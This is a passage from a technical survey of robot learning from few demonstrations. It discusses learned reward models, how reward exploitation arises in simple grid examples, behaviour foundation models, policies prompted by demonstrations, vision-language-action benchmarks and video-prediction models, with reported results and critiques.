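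A policy can learn to exploit errors in a frozen reward model, which was one of DVD's problems as a baseline in Liu and Zhang's experiments. GAIL is less vulnerable because its discriminator keeps training and learns to reject anything the demonstrator didn't do, including good behaviour. Freezing the reward model avoids penalising good behaviour in this way, but it also means that errors the policy exploits are never corrected.

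Even an accurate progress score can lead to bad behaviour if the robot receives it as a reward at every step. On the grid, (5, 4) is one move from the ball, so its progress is 7/8. A robot that stays there by pushing against the right-hand edge collects 0.875 per move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this adds up to $0.875/(1-0.9) = 8.75$, whereas moving to the ball earns 1 and ends the trip. The robot therefore maximizes its reward by staying next to the ball forever. ReWiND addresses this by adding a bonus for success, which would have to exceed 7.75 here.

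The severity of exploitation depends on how far the policy strays from the reward model's training data. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues compared several versions of a reward model and found a correlation of 0.83 between its accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of policies trained on it. This suggests that an offline test can predict which reward will work. However, the policies had already learned from demonstrations of the same tasks, so they probably reached unfamiliar states less often than a policy trained from scratch would.

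Testing a reward model only on successful videos can be very misleading. When Zhang and colleagues left the 20 Meta-World training tasks out of ReWiND's data and kept only the public recordings, the model's score still tracked progress in successful videos of unseen tasks almost as well as before (a rank correlation of 0.77, down from 0.79). But the figure for how well it ranked failures, near misses and successes fell from 0.82 to 0.18. The second result matters more because a policy in training mostly fails, at least at first.

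### Learning from failed attempts

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this weakness comes from training on demonstrations. An expert nearly always gets closer to success as a recording goes on, whereas a robot that is still learning may approach the goal, drop the object, recover and fail anyway. The paper's model, eVTA$_0$, therefore learns from a policy's own attempts, each labelled only with whether it succeeded.

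The reward is based on the probability that the attempt will succeed, given everything observed so far:

$$p_t = P(S=1 \mid o_0,\ldots,o_t),$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This probability has a useful property: today's value is the average of tomorrow's possible values. Suppose a clumsy robot at (5, 1) moves up half the time, to a cell from which it reaches the ball on 60% of trips, and otherwise goes somewhere from which it never does. Its chance of success at (5, 1) is $0.5\times0.6 + 0.5\times0 = 0.3$. A model can therefore learn backwards from the end of each attempt:

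1. At the last frame, the target for the model's output is the outcome, 1 or 0.
2. At every earlier frame, the target is the prediction for an input that also includes the next frame, made by a slowly updated copy of the model.
3. Training reduces the squared difference between the output and the target.

Labelling every frame with the final outcome would give the same answer with unlimited data. With 1,600 attempts it works less well, because a nearly perfect attempt that fails at the end is labelled zero throughout. In the researchers' comparison, the step-by-step method tracked time in successful demonstrations much better (a rank correlation of 0.84 against 0.37), and the two methods distinguished success from failure about equally well. The researchers also depart from the basic method by giving failed attempts partial credit if they resemble successful ones.

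During practice, the robot receives a reward of $p_t - 1$ at each step. This reward is negative while success remains uncertain, so a robot that hovers keeps accumulating penalties until the task ends.

The table compares eVTA$_0$ with two other general-purpose models on LIBERO and Meta-World, two collections of simulated robot-arm tasks. GVL prompts a general model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress from video frames. Robometer learns to estimate progress from demonstrations and also compares better attempts with worse ones. "Forwards" measures whether the score rises during a successful demonstration, "backwards" measures whether it falls when the demonstration runs in reverse, and "outcome" measures how well the score separates successes from failures. The best possible value for each measure is 1.

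| Model | LIBERO, forwards | LIBERO, backwards | LIBERO, outcome | Meta-World, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVL with GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Robometer as released | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Robometer after fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| eVTA$_0$ | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The second row counts against the idea of a universal reward model. Despite its large-scale pretraining, Robometer was nearly useless on LIBERO until it had trained on 400 demonstrations and 452 failures from the benchmark. After that, it was better than eVTA$_0$ at following successful demonstrations and worse at everything else in the table. However, the outcome test gives eVTA$_0$ an advantage, because the same policy produced both eVTA$_0$'s training attempts and the test attempts.

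The policy training results don't have that problem, because the training used a different policy. Wu and colleagues started from a pretrained vision-language-action model that had seen one demonstration of each LIBERO task, and gave it 6,400 practice attempts on each of four groups of tasks. With eVTA$_0$'s reward, success rose by between 5.4 and 13.8 percentage points. On the group with the longest tasks it rose by 10.8 points, compared with 2.2 for a handcrafted reward. A reward for success alone lowered it by 1.4 points there, and Robometer's reward lowered it by 13.8. These runs used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

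On a real arm, the researchers also updated the reward model as the policy improved. They trained it on 50 attempts, improved the policy, collected 50 more attempts and repeated both steps. Successes rose from 32 to 42 out of 50 at picking up a carrot from a moving conveyor, and from 30 to 43 at stacking one shuttlecock on another. When the shuttlecock was further away than in the demonstrations, successes rose from 0 to 7 out of 10. A reward model trained once, on all 100 attempts, led to 36 and 39 successes on the two main tasks, so the benefit of updating is plausible but could be chance. Updating the reward model keeps the protection that freezing it removes. It also avoids GAIL's drawback, because new behaviour gets a low score only if it tends to fail.

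These results don't test new tasks, because the 1,600 training attempts covered every task in each benchmark. New tasks also pose a problem in principle, because the probability of success depends on the policy. If the policy never succeeds at a task, the correct probability is zero everywhere, and the reward gives no information about what to do differently. The model might still give useful scores by analogy with other tasks, but it would have to generalise beyond its training target.

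### Rewards that ignore appearance

The models so far learn from pixels, so a new camera angle or a differently coloured box can change the score. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, published in May 2026, remove appearance from the input instead of hoping that a large dataset will teach a model to ignore it. Their method, FLORA, builds a reward from five demonstrations of one task:

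1. A person or an object detector marks the things that matter, such as the gripper, a box and its lid. This happens once per type of task.
2. A pretrained tracker follows points on these things in three dimensions, and the system expresses their positions relative to the objects. It discards colours, textures and background.
3. A large language model writes a short program that turns the positions into a progress score, and a numerical search adjusts the thresholds and weights in it.
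4. The language model sees how the best programs did, including on demonstrations withheld from the numerical search, and writes improved ones.

The robot then receives a potential-shaping reward for the change in progress at each step, plus a bonus the first time it reaches each of several milestones. Hovering at (5, 4) would earn $0.9\times0.875-0.875$, or about −0.09 per move, instead of 0.875.

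FLORA itself wasn't trained in advance on many tasks, but it uses a tracker and a language model that were, and these bring general knowledge about how objects move and what opening a box involves. Five demonstrations are enough because the program can combine this knowledge only in simple ways. Replacing the program with a neural network that received the same tracked points made the score follow time in successful demonstrations slightly better (0.99 against 0.97), but lowered its rank correlation on attempts of varying quality from 0.80 to 0.60.

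In real-world tests, the researchers learned a reward for opening a box, then reused it unchanged while a robot practised for 30 minutes under altered conditions. They compared this approach with a version of ReWiND that had also trained on demonstrations of the task. The table shows successes out of 20.

| Change | ReWiND's reward | FLORA's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 10 | 20 |
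| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by almost 45° | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 17 |

The new boxes differed in colour, texture and size but had the same kind of hinge. The reward therefore still works when the layout, viewpoint and appearance differ from those in the target demonstrations. A box with a sliding lid would move differently, and the program would probably be wrong about it.

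The five demonstrations also have to differ from one another. In a simulated lever-pulling task, the demonstrations normally covered the full range of positions. When they covered only an eighth of it, the rank correlation for attempts at unfamiliar positions fell from 0.92 to 0.17, although performance at familiar positions stayed the same. As with the ball and its corner, adding more demonstrations from the same narrow range would not help.

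Xu and colleagues say that their formulation eliminates reward hacking by construction, which is true in a limited sense. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so a robot that finds that policy will do the task properly even if the learned program is poor. But this guarantee depends on a separate reward of 1 for success, which the environment has to supply. That reward defines the task, and the program is only meant to speed up practice. A poor program can still slow practice down or trap the robot. For example, if a peg jams in its hole, the robot should pull it back a little and try again, but the program penalises this as lost progress.

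### Preparing the policies in advance too

A robot with a pretrained reward model still has to practise each new task. A second design, the *behaviour foundation model*, moves that practice into pretraining by learning policies for a huge range of rewards before anyone has chosen a task. A demonstration then only selects one of these policies.

Most of these models use forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. The system learns a policy $\pi_z$ for every vector $z$, and two networks, $F$ and $B$, such that

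$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$$

approximates how much discounted time the robot will spend in state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$, relative to how common $s'$ is in the training data. Multiplying this time by the reward in each state and adding up gives the expected return. For any reward $r$ that depends on the state, the return is therefore

$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r,\qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)B(s)\right],$$

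where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. Since $\pi_z$ chooses the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, the system can look up a policy for a new reward by computing one average.

A demonstration with states $s_1,\ldots,s_n$ works in the same way. If we reward each state in proportion to how much more common it is in the demonstration than in the training data, the average simplifies to

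$$z_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}B(s_i).$$

*Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta et al., 2024) examines this and several other ways of getting $z$ from a few demonstrations. In simulated control tasks, the resulting policies matched and often outperformed those from the best methods that learn each task from recorded data. They took seconds to produce instead of hours.

The vector can only express what the features in $B$ distinguish. Suppose the only features on the grid are the column and the row, measured from the centre. Over all the cells in the three trips, including the final one, the average column is 4.21 and the average row is 2.25, so $z_D = (1.21, -0.75)$. This rewards being far to the right and near the bottom, so the robot drives to the lower right corner instead of the ball. A patrol around the edge averages out to $(0, 0)$, which expresses no preference.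 More features would help in both cases. Encoding only the last state of each trip would also lead the robot to the upper right corner, but this requires knowing that only the end of the trip matters, which isn't true of the patrol.

The other limit is the set of policies. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) trained Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated humanoid. Training on arbitrary rewards tends to produce many useless movements, so they used recordings of human motion and a discriminator to push the policies towards states like those people pass through. Without further training, the model can follow a recorded movement, reach a given pose or maximise a given reward, and its results are competitive with methods that train for each task separately.

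This makes the model more useful for human-like movement and ties it more closely to the recordings. A requested movement can be new, but the model has to produce it from policies it already has, for the body it trained on. A new demonstration selects among these policies without adding any. $F$ encodes the training dynamics, so its predictions will be wrong if a leg is disabled or a wall is moved, and the model can't correct them without more training.

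### Recognising success without being able to achieve it

Because a reward model only watches a task and doesn't control the robot, it can use human videos, sentences and recordings of related tasks to learn to recognise tasks that no robot has performed. The best evidence is ReWiND's ranking of attempts at its 17 held-out tasks, which shows that the model can usually tell a better attempt from a worse one when the scene is familiar and the motion is new. The model is less reliable where its training data has gaps. For example, the score failed to follow progress in a video of two arms scrubbing a plate, probably because the public recordings showed no two-armed robots and the sponge was partly hidden from the camera.

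A reward model that can tell which of two attempts is better may also be unable to tell when the task is done. In ReWiND's experiments, the range of scores varied from one unseen task to another, so no fixed threshold could mark success, and the researchers had a person signal it during practice. FLORA also relies on a success signal, and eVTA$_0$ needs the outcomes of past attempts. On a new task, these models can mostly guide a robot towards success, but people or the environment still have to confirm it.

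Training a robot to perform the task requires more than recognising when the task has been done. Suppose a reward model judges patrols on the grid perfectly, giving 1 for a complete lap of the edge in 16 moves and 0 for anything else. A robot that starts on the edge and moves at random completes such a lap once in about 2.1 billion attempts, so it will almost certainly never receive a reward. If the score instead rises with every further cell along the edge, the robot only has to find one good move at a time. But the model then has to score unfinished patrols correctly too, which is harder than recognising a finished one.

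In these systems, the policy often limits the robot more than the reward does. Zhang and colleagues chose the eight tasks for policy training because the pretrained policy already behaved reasonably on them. On the real robot, the reward did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong task, partly because the training method kept the policy close to its earlier behaviour. FLORA needed five demonstrations to learn a reward for unscrewing a light bulb, but the policy needed 20 to get started, and after an hour of practice it succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. Even if a reward correctly scores behaviour far from anything in the robot's training, the robot may never produce that behaviour because it has no practical way of finding it.

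## Policies that read a demonstration or an instruction

Some policies take a description of the task as an input, so they can attempt a new task without practising it first. Designers train such a policy once, on many tasks, and pair each training example with a description, which can be a recorded demonstration, a video of a person or a sentence. For a new task, a person supplies a new description, and the policy acts on it straight away with the same weights. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this in-context learning, a term taken from language models that pick up a task from a few examples in their prompt. The paper points out that a packing robot may be able to grasp every part and still need a demonstration to learn the order. The first test it proposes is to change only the description and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

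### Training on pairs of demonstrations

An early policy of this kind comes from *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, by Duan and co-authors (2017). The training is still behaviour cloning, but on pairs. The algorithm draws two demonstrations of the same task, $d$ and $d'$. The policy receives the whole of $d$ together with one state from $d'$, and has to predict the demonstrator's action in that state:

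$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{d,\,d'\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\sum_{(s,a)\in d'}\log\pi(a\mid s,d)\right].$$

Suppose every training grid contains a red, a blue and a green object in random cells. In one pair, both trips go to blue, but blue is at (2, 5) in the first scene and at (4, 1) in the second. Neither repeating the first trip's moves nor driving to a fixed corner works in the second scene. The rule that works across all pairs is to find the colour where $d$ ends and drive to that colour. If the two scenes were identical, the policy could replay $d$. It could ignore $d$ if each scene held only one object, as Yin and colleagues warned.

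After training, the robot reads one of the three trips to the red ball and can then drive directly to the ball from (2, 4), as it drove to other objects in training. Such a policy therefore contradicts the narrow claim, almost by design, but not the broad one. Because it is still a clone, covariate shift can lead it into states that are missing from its training data.

In *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (2017), Finn and co-authors used the same kind of pairs to train a policy that adapts by taking a gradient step on $d$ before it acts. MandRIL later applied this idea to rewards. A policy that reads the demonstration needs no such step and can refer back to the recording at every moment.

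ICRT (Letian Fu and co-authors, 2025) gives a transformer the raw recording of a demonstration, including camera images, arm positions and commands. It was trained on 1,098 recordings of 29 tasks on a single tabletop, all built from six basic motions. It could carry out new tasks from a prompt, but its designers could not find out what this ability depended on because collecting data and testing on a real robot was too expensive.

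### Unseen drawings and unseen combinations

Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, investigated this with tasks that a program can generate by the thousand. They call the recorded demonstration a behaviour prompt. Their policy, BPP, works as follows:

1. It divides the prompt into chunks, usually of one second. Each chunk contains one camera image, one arm position and all the actions up to the next chunk.
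2. It compresses each chunk into a single vector.
3. At each moment of its own attempt, it compares what the camera shows now with all the chunks and draws most on the relevant ones. This is the attention mechanism familiar from language models.
4. A diffusion network turns the result and the current observation into the next few actions.

The policy learns from the pairs which moments in the two demonstrations correspond, without anyone labelling them. For the real-world experiments, the researchers built a hand-held gripper with an iPhone attached, so a person can record a prompt without a robot.

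In the largest experiment, a policy learned to reproduce drawings. It trained on 2,000 computer-generated drawings with five demonstrations each, with the board at a different angle every time. It was then tested on 50 new drawings by a person. It received one recording of each and had to reproduce the drawing with the board at another angle. Its error was 80.7% lower than that of a policy with the same action network that received only a picture of the finished drawing. On a real arm, after training on 1,000 drawings, the reduction was 47.9%.

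A second set of experiments used a simulated table from LIBERO and compared the prompt with an instruction in words. In the combination test, the robot must pick up one of two identical bowls and put it in one of nine places. The researchers held out ten pairings in which the bowl and the place had each appeared in training, but never together. In the chain test, the robot performs two steps in a row, such as turning on a stove and then moving an object. Ten of these sequences were new.

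| Test | New relative to training | Compared with | Result with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing, simulated | 50 drawings | Goal image | Error 80.7% lower |
| Drawing, real arm | Six drawings | Goal image | Error 47.9% lower |
| Bowls | Ten combinations | Instruction | Success 13.2% higher |
| Chains, second step also trained on its own | Ten sequences | Instruction | Success 10.7% higher |
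| Chains, second step not trained on its own | Ten sequences | Instruction | Success 20.8% higher |

The last two rows differ in how well training prepared the policy for the transition between the two steps. In the easier version, the training data included the second step alone, in a scene where the first was already complete. The harder version had no such data. For example, the policy had never put a bottle on the cabinet while the drawer below it was open. The prompt helped about twice as much in the harder version, presumably because it shows what the sentence leaves out. BPP also did about as well as a fine-tuned version of $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model (VLA) with far more pretraining.

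The goal image is a weak baseline because a finished drawing doesn't show where to start or which line comes next. Language is a fairer comparison because a sentence names every step, and BPP's gains over it are smaller. Compared with ICRT, which also reads the demonstration, BPP reduced the drawing error from 5.07 to 3.43. Most of that reduction came from the diffusion network, since BPP's error was 4.84 when it used ICRT's simpler way of choosing actions.

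### Many tasks or many demonstrations of each

Patel and colleagues found that, with the total number of demonstrations fixed, the policy handled new drawings better when it was trained on a few demonstrations each of many drawings than on many demonstrations each of a few. With few training tasks, it hardly learned to follow new prompts. The error on unseen drawings kept falling until the training set reached roughly 1,000 drawings, while on LIBERO a few hundred training tasks were enough for the prompt to help.

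A rough calculation suggests why variety matters. A policy needs only $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits from the prompt to tell three equally likely tasks apart, and almost any accidental difference between the recordings will supply them. If the trips to blue in the training data happen to be longer than the others, the policy can use the length of the recording and ignore the colour. Telling 2,000 tasks apart takes about 11 bits, which few shortcuts provide. The policy then has to use what the demonstration shows, and this also works for drawing number 2,001.

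The kind of variety in the training drawings also matters. The program made each drawing by joining lines, circles, ovals and curves. Policies trained only on drawings with one to three of these parts did poorly on complex new ones. Training on drawings with four to six parts gave the best results but required a much larger dataset. So the policy handles new drawings like those it trained on, but doesn't easily extend to more complex ones.

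At the opposite end of the scale, a two-armed robot learned just three ways of folding a sweater. It then received either a new demonstration of one of them or the name of the method in words. The table gives successes out of 25.

| Fold | Instruction | Demonstration | Failures with the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 24 | 19 | Dropped the sleeve (4), folded the right arm (1), folded the bottom up (1) |
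| Right arm | 25 | 25 | None |
| Bottom up | 25 | 15 | Folded the right arm (6), began correctly and then folded the left sleeve (4) |

The robot had trained on all of these folds, and only the recordings were new, yet it did worse with a full demonstration than with a few words. Patel and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in a demonstration, such as how long it lasts and how the sweater lies, hides the little information needed to tell three tasks apart. They attribute the failures to misidentifying the task rather than to a lack of skill. That fits 12 of the 16 failures, in which the robot performed some or all of the wrong fold, but the other four, in which it dropped a sleeve, look more like a lack of skill.

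The explanation is plausible, but the laundry test doesn't establish it. The researchers trained each policy once and didn't train a version with more folds, so the evidence for the link to task diversity comes from the drawing experiments.

### What the policy takes from the prompt

The researchers tracked how the policy used a demonstration by recording which chunks it attended to. When the policy was drawing, its attention moved steadily along the prompt, always near the part that matched the current state of the board. On the LIBERO tasks, its attention jumped between milestones, such as the next object to pick up.

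One test returned the board to an earlier state halfway through a drawing. BPP's attention moved back from the eleventh chunk of the prompt to the seventh, which showed a similar board, and continued from there. In such tests, BPP's error grew by 5.5, compared with 10.5 for ICRT, which keeps its whole attempt in memory, including lines no longer on the board.

The policy needed a detailed recording. Without images it couldn't find its place in the prompt, and without actions it drew less accurately. With fewer than one image per second it had trouble following new drawings. Sloppy demonstrations affected it less. Slowing the prompt down by a quarter raised the error from 3.43 to 3.64, and adding three pauses raised it to 4.26.

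So BPP treats the demonstration as a series of subgoals and follows them in order. This is ideal for a drawing, where the route is the task, but less obviously what we want for the ball on the grid. A policy that learned to follow prompts this closely would probably drive along the bottom row and up the right-hand column because the demonstrator did, even from a cell with a shorter route. The training objective rewards predicting another demonstration of the task, so it doesn't encourage the policy to find a better way than the demonstrator's.

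Patel and colleagues acknowledge the main gaps in their evaluation. The prompt and the test always shared the same scene and objects, the new LIBERO tasks recombined known skills, and no experiment tested whether one prompt can teach a basic motion that the robot has never made.

### Aligning and replaying a demonstration

A robot can also use a single demonstration without having learned from thousands of others, if its designer builds in a way to apply demonstrations to new situations. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) splits every task into an alignment phase, in which the arm moves to a suitable position near the object, and an interaction phase, in which it handles the object. Only the interaction phase needs a demonstration, because the arm can take any route to the starting position.

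Their method, MT3, stores the demonstrations and searches them at test time. It first keeps those whose description names the right skill, then picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position. Next it estimates how the object has moved since that recording and moves the starting position of the arm in the same way. If $T_{\text{obj}}$ and $T'_{\text{obj}}$ are the object's position and orientation in the recording and now, written as matrices, and $T_{\text{arm}}$ is where the recorded interaction began, the new starting pose is

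$$T'_{\text{arm}} = T'_{\text{obj}}\,T_{\text{obj}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{arm}}.$$

The arm travels there and replays the recorded motion without looking at the result.

On the grid, suppose the interaction phase is the last two moves, both up, ending on the ball. If the ball is now at (2, 4), the robot finds its own way to (2, 2) and replays the two moves. If there is a block at (2, 3), the robot pushes against it, because it replays the moves without checking for obstacles. If the ball is at (2, 1), the method can't be used, because the starting cell would be below the edge of the grid.

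Where these assumptions hold, very few demonstrations are enough. In controlled tests on a real arm, MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than every alternative did with 50, including a single cloned policy for the whole movement. In a larger experiment, the robot learned 1,000 everyday tasks from one demonstration each, all recorded in 17 hours. It succeeded in 78.25% of attempts at these tasks and in 68% of attempts at 100 others.

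The paper's labels "seen" and "unseen" don't correspond to the two claims about learning from demonstrations. A "seen" task had one demonstration, but in the test the object was in a different place, turned by up to 45° and surrounded by clutter. The 78% is therefore evidence against the narrow claim, at least for new layouts. An "unseen" task involved a new object but a familiar kind of skill, and the robot reused the motion from the most similar object in memory. It could not produce an unrecorded motion, even one halfway between two recordings.

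The failures follow from the system's assumptions. It aligned objects by their overall shape, so it sometimes failed to account for a kettle's spout and approached from the wrong side. Inserting a plug requires millimetre precision, and a replayed motion can't correct a small error. Nor can it adapt to fabric, which behaves differently each time. About a fifth of the failures came from tasks with a tool or object already in the gripper, usually because it was held differently than in the demonstration.

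Cloning made better use of variety. A single policy trained on 150 demonstrations of 50 tasks did about as well as one trained on 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect cloning to overtake their method once there is enough data, because their method replays one recording and can't combine what several recordings show.

### Following a constraint instead of a path

Replaying a demonstrated path is a poor way to open a door whose handle turns further than the one in the demonstration. In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Li and Brock (2026) instead use the recording to build a policy made up of stages and the events that end them, such as making or breaking contact. They assume that every stage is one of four types: motion in free space, sliding along a surface, moving along a straight track like a drawer, or turning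 about an axis like a handle. For a door, the policy might be "turn the handle until the door gives way, then pull". The policy doesn't specify the angle, which the robot finds by pressing gently and following the directions in which the handle can move.

A single recording often fits more than one type. A hand that moves in a straight line may be pulling a drawer along its rails or sliding a block across a table. To find out which, the robot replays the demonstration and pushes sideways halfway through, since a drawer resists the push and a block doesn't. This test requires no second demonstration and no other tasks.

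The abstract reports over 90% success on seven real tasks, including locks with keys, a coffee machine and furniture assembly. "Single demonstration" slightly understates the human input, because a person also steps in when the robot fails and shows it how to recover, and each correction becomes part of the policy. The method also can't represent a stage that fits none of its four types, and stirring a thick sauce would be difficult to describe with those types.

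MT3 and Li and Brock's method are designed around a task structure that BPP has to learn from thousands of pairs. Both can handle a task unlike any the robot has performed before if the task has that structure.

### Following instructions without a demonstration

Vision-language-action models usually receive only a sentence as the task description, so the entire behaviour has to come from training. They succeed on nearly all attempts at familiar benchmark tasks but do much worse on unfamiliar ones. AGNOSTOS, a 2025 benchmark, tested leading models on tasks absent from their robot training, and *Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models largely failed.

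In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of 12 models, all trained on LIBERO, in 270 simulated scenarios. On average, the models succeeded 32.9% of the time on in-distribution tasks, which were new but used the same kinds of objects, layouts and instructions as LIBERO. The average fell to 7.2% on out-of-distribution tasks, which had a structure, object, layout, wording or combination that LIBERO lacks. The table shows seven of the models.

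| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overall | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 3 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 45.5 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 2.9 | 33.6 | 47.2 | 14.8 |
| Evo-1 | 0.77 | 24.8 | 36.3 | 6.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 24.3 | 37.3 | 3.2 |
| UniVLA | 9 | 23.6 | 37.2 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 0.9 | 22.9 | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 7 | 8.0 | 12.3 | 0.9 |

SimpleVLA-RL's reported success rate on LIBERO itself was 99.1%. New combinations of skills were the hardest, with an average success rate of 2.8% out of distribution, and nine of the 12 models failed every one.

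Larger models did not do consistently better. The five with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 19.2%, and the seven smaller ones averaged 24.5%, or 19.1% without $\pi_{0.5}$. The models also differ in design and training data, so size may still help, but all five larger models still had the problem.

The absolute success rates are probably somewhat too low. Each attempt had to finish within 1.1 times the average number of steps a person needed, so a robot that did the right thing too slowly counted as a failure. However, the 45.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$ may overstate how well it handles new tasks. The benchmark measures distance from LIBERO, but $\pi_{0.5}$ had also trained on a wide range of other data, so some tasks new relative to LIBERO may have resembled tasks in that data.

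Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on some of the scenarios that every model had failed, and on variations of them. Its success rate on other scenarios of this kind rose by 72.4 percentage points, so the model could evidently learn such tasks. But it was trained on 5,200 demonstrations, which is very different from learning a task from three examples, and it was tested on only six scenarios.

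### Predicting a video of the task first

Zhou and colleagues argue that a sentence often leaves out too much and that a video of a person is a better description. Their model, Zero-WAM, watches such a video and first predicts what the robot's own camera will show if the robot does the same task. A second network then works out which actions would produce the predicted images. If $x$ is the next piece of robot video, $a$ the actions that go with it, $h$ the history so far and $c$ the description of the task, the model splits the problem into

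$$p(x,a\mid h,c) = p_{\text{video}}(x\mid h,c)\;p_{\text{action}}(a\mid h,x).$$

The second network can also receive a written instruction, but it never receives the human video. The idea is that choosing the actions takes little knowledge of the task. Moving a gripper ten centimetres to the left looks much the same whether the robot is stamping a document or stacking blocks. The video network is meant to handle the unfamiliar part of the task, because it began as a general video generator and was trained on far more varied material than any robot.

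Pairs of human and robot recordings are scarce, so the researchers made them. They used commercial image and video models to turn each robot recording into a video of human hands doing the same task, often in a different room with different objects. This produced 74,200 pairs covering 8,600 tasks. They also sampled their ordinary robot data by task, so that a few tasks with very many recordings wouldn't dominate.

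The main test used RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark with two robot arms. The model trained on 43 of the benchmark's tasks, then attempted the other seven without further training. It succeeded in 47.0% of attempts, against 17.5% for LingBot-VA, a similar model that received written instructions. The model's success rate ranged from 84.9% at placing an empty cup to 9.0% at stacking three blocks, a task LingBot-VA never completed.

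Much of this gain didn't come from the human video. The next table lists four versions by their training and the kind of description they received.

| Robot training | Written instruction | Human video |
|---|---|---|
| The 43 RoboTwin tasks only | 11.0% | 36.4% |
| Also thousands of other tasks | 39.4% | 47.0% |

The video more than tripled the success rate of a model with little robot training, and added about eight percentage points for a model trained on thousands of tasks. Broad training and a detailed description seem to partly substitute for each other, because a robot that has performed many similar tasks can fill in what a short instruction leaves out.

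The model can also learn to ignore the human video. During training, a robot's next movement usually follows from the previous one, so a network can predict it well without using the video. It then ignores the video on a new task, where it needs that information. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues also trained the network to predict several later moments, which depend more on the goal of the task. Without this objective, success fell from 47.0% to 28.6%, lower than the version that received only text. Yin and colleagues found the same failure in meta-learning, and here it occurs in a model with billions of parameters.

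The researchers tested new arrangements of three known kinds of task on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. Zero-WAM put an object in the right container 16 times, compared with 13 for LingBot-VA, a difference that could easily be chance. Zero-WAM succeeded 10 times at moving three objects in the order shown, compared with 3 for LingBot-VA, and 5 times at inserting two table legs into the right holes, compared with none.

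The success rates are more certain than the novelty of the seven simulated tasks. Those tasks were absent from the RoboTwin training, but the model's 8,600 training tasks very likely included putting a cup on a surface. The researchers also generated the prompts from robot recordings of the held-out tasks instead of filming real people. The results are clear evidence against the narrow claim, since the robot had no robot demonstrations of these tasks, but they do little to weaken the broad claim.

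Two companies also report robots that perform a task after a single demonstration in the prompt. Generalist, in a 2026 blog post on its model GEN-1.5, says the ability emerged from training on long recordings. Skild AI, in an August 2026 post on its model S1, says it trained for the ability explicitly. According to Patel and colleagues' summary of these posts, Generalist credits the scale of pretraining and Skild AI credits the diversity of tasks. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither provides controlled comparisons that would separate the two explanations. The drawing experiments support Skild AI's explanation, but they were on a much smaller scale and did not test the effect of pretraining.

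### Finding the rule and carrying it out

Outside robotics, systems have become very good at one half of the problem, inferring an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and must apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

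The puzzles are easier than a robot's task in two ways. The solver can test each rule against the examples before it answers, and carrying out the rule only requires filling in squares. A robot that suspects the demonstrator wanted the bottom of the sweater folded up can also check its guess against the recording, but it has to touch the sweater to find out whether it can make the fold. The robots in these experiments fail both at identifying the task and at carrying it out. With three folds to choose from, BPP often folded the wrong part of the sweater competently. Zero-WAM failed in 91% of its attempts to stack three blocks, even though a person could have described the goal in four words.

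## Finding a new task inside a frozen generative model

A policy that reads an instruction depends on someone finding the right words. *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* presents a method that searches for the description automatically. Netanyahu and colleagues first train a model to generate behaviour from written task descriptions. They then freeze its weights, take a few unlabelled recordings of a new task, and look for the input that makes the model most likely to generate those recordings. That input is a vector and doesn't have to correspond to any sentence, which helps with tasks that are hard to put into words, such as a style of movement.

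Let $G_\theta(\tau\mid c,s_0)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ generates the sequence of states $\tau$, given a description $c$ and a starting state $s_0$. Pretraining adjusts $\theta$. Learning a new task keeps $\theta$ fixed and solves

$$\tilde c = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\left[\log G_\theta(\tau\mid c,s_0)\right],$$

where $D$ contains the new demonstrations. Like behaviour cloning, this objective only asks for behaviour that resembles the recordings. But the search can only choose among behaviours that the frozen model is able to generate, and a model trained on many tasks should generate sensible behaviour from other starting states too.

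The idea comes from image generation. Gal and colleagues' textual inversion finds a new "word" for an object from a few photographs, without changing the image generator. *LEAD* (2024) applied the method to human motion, and *Reenact Anything* (2024) used it to copy the motion in a single video clip.

### Generating behaviour from noise

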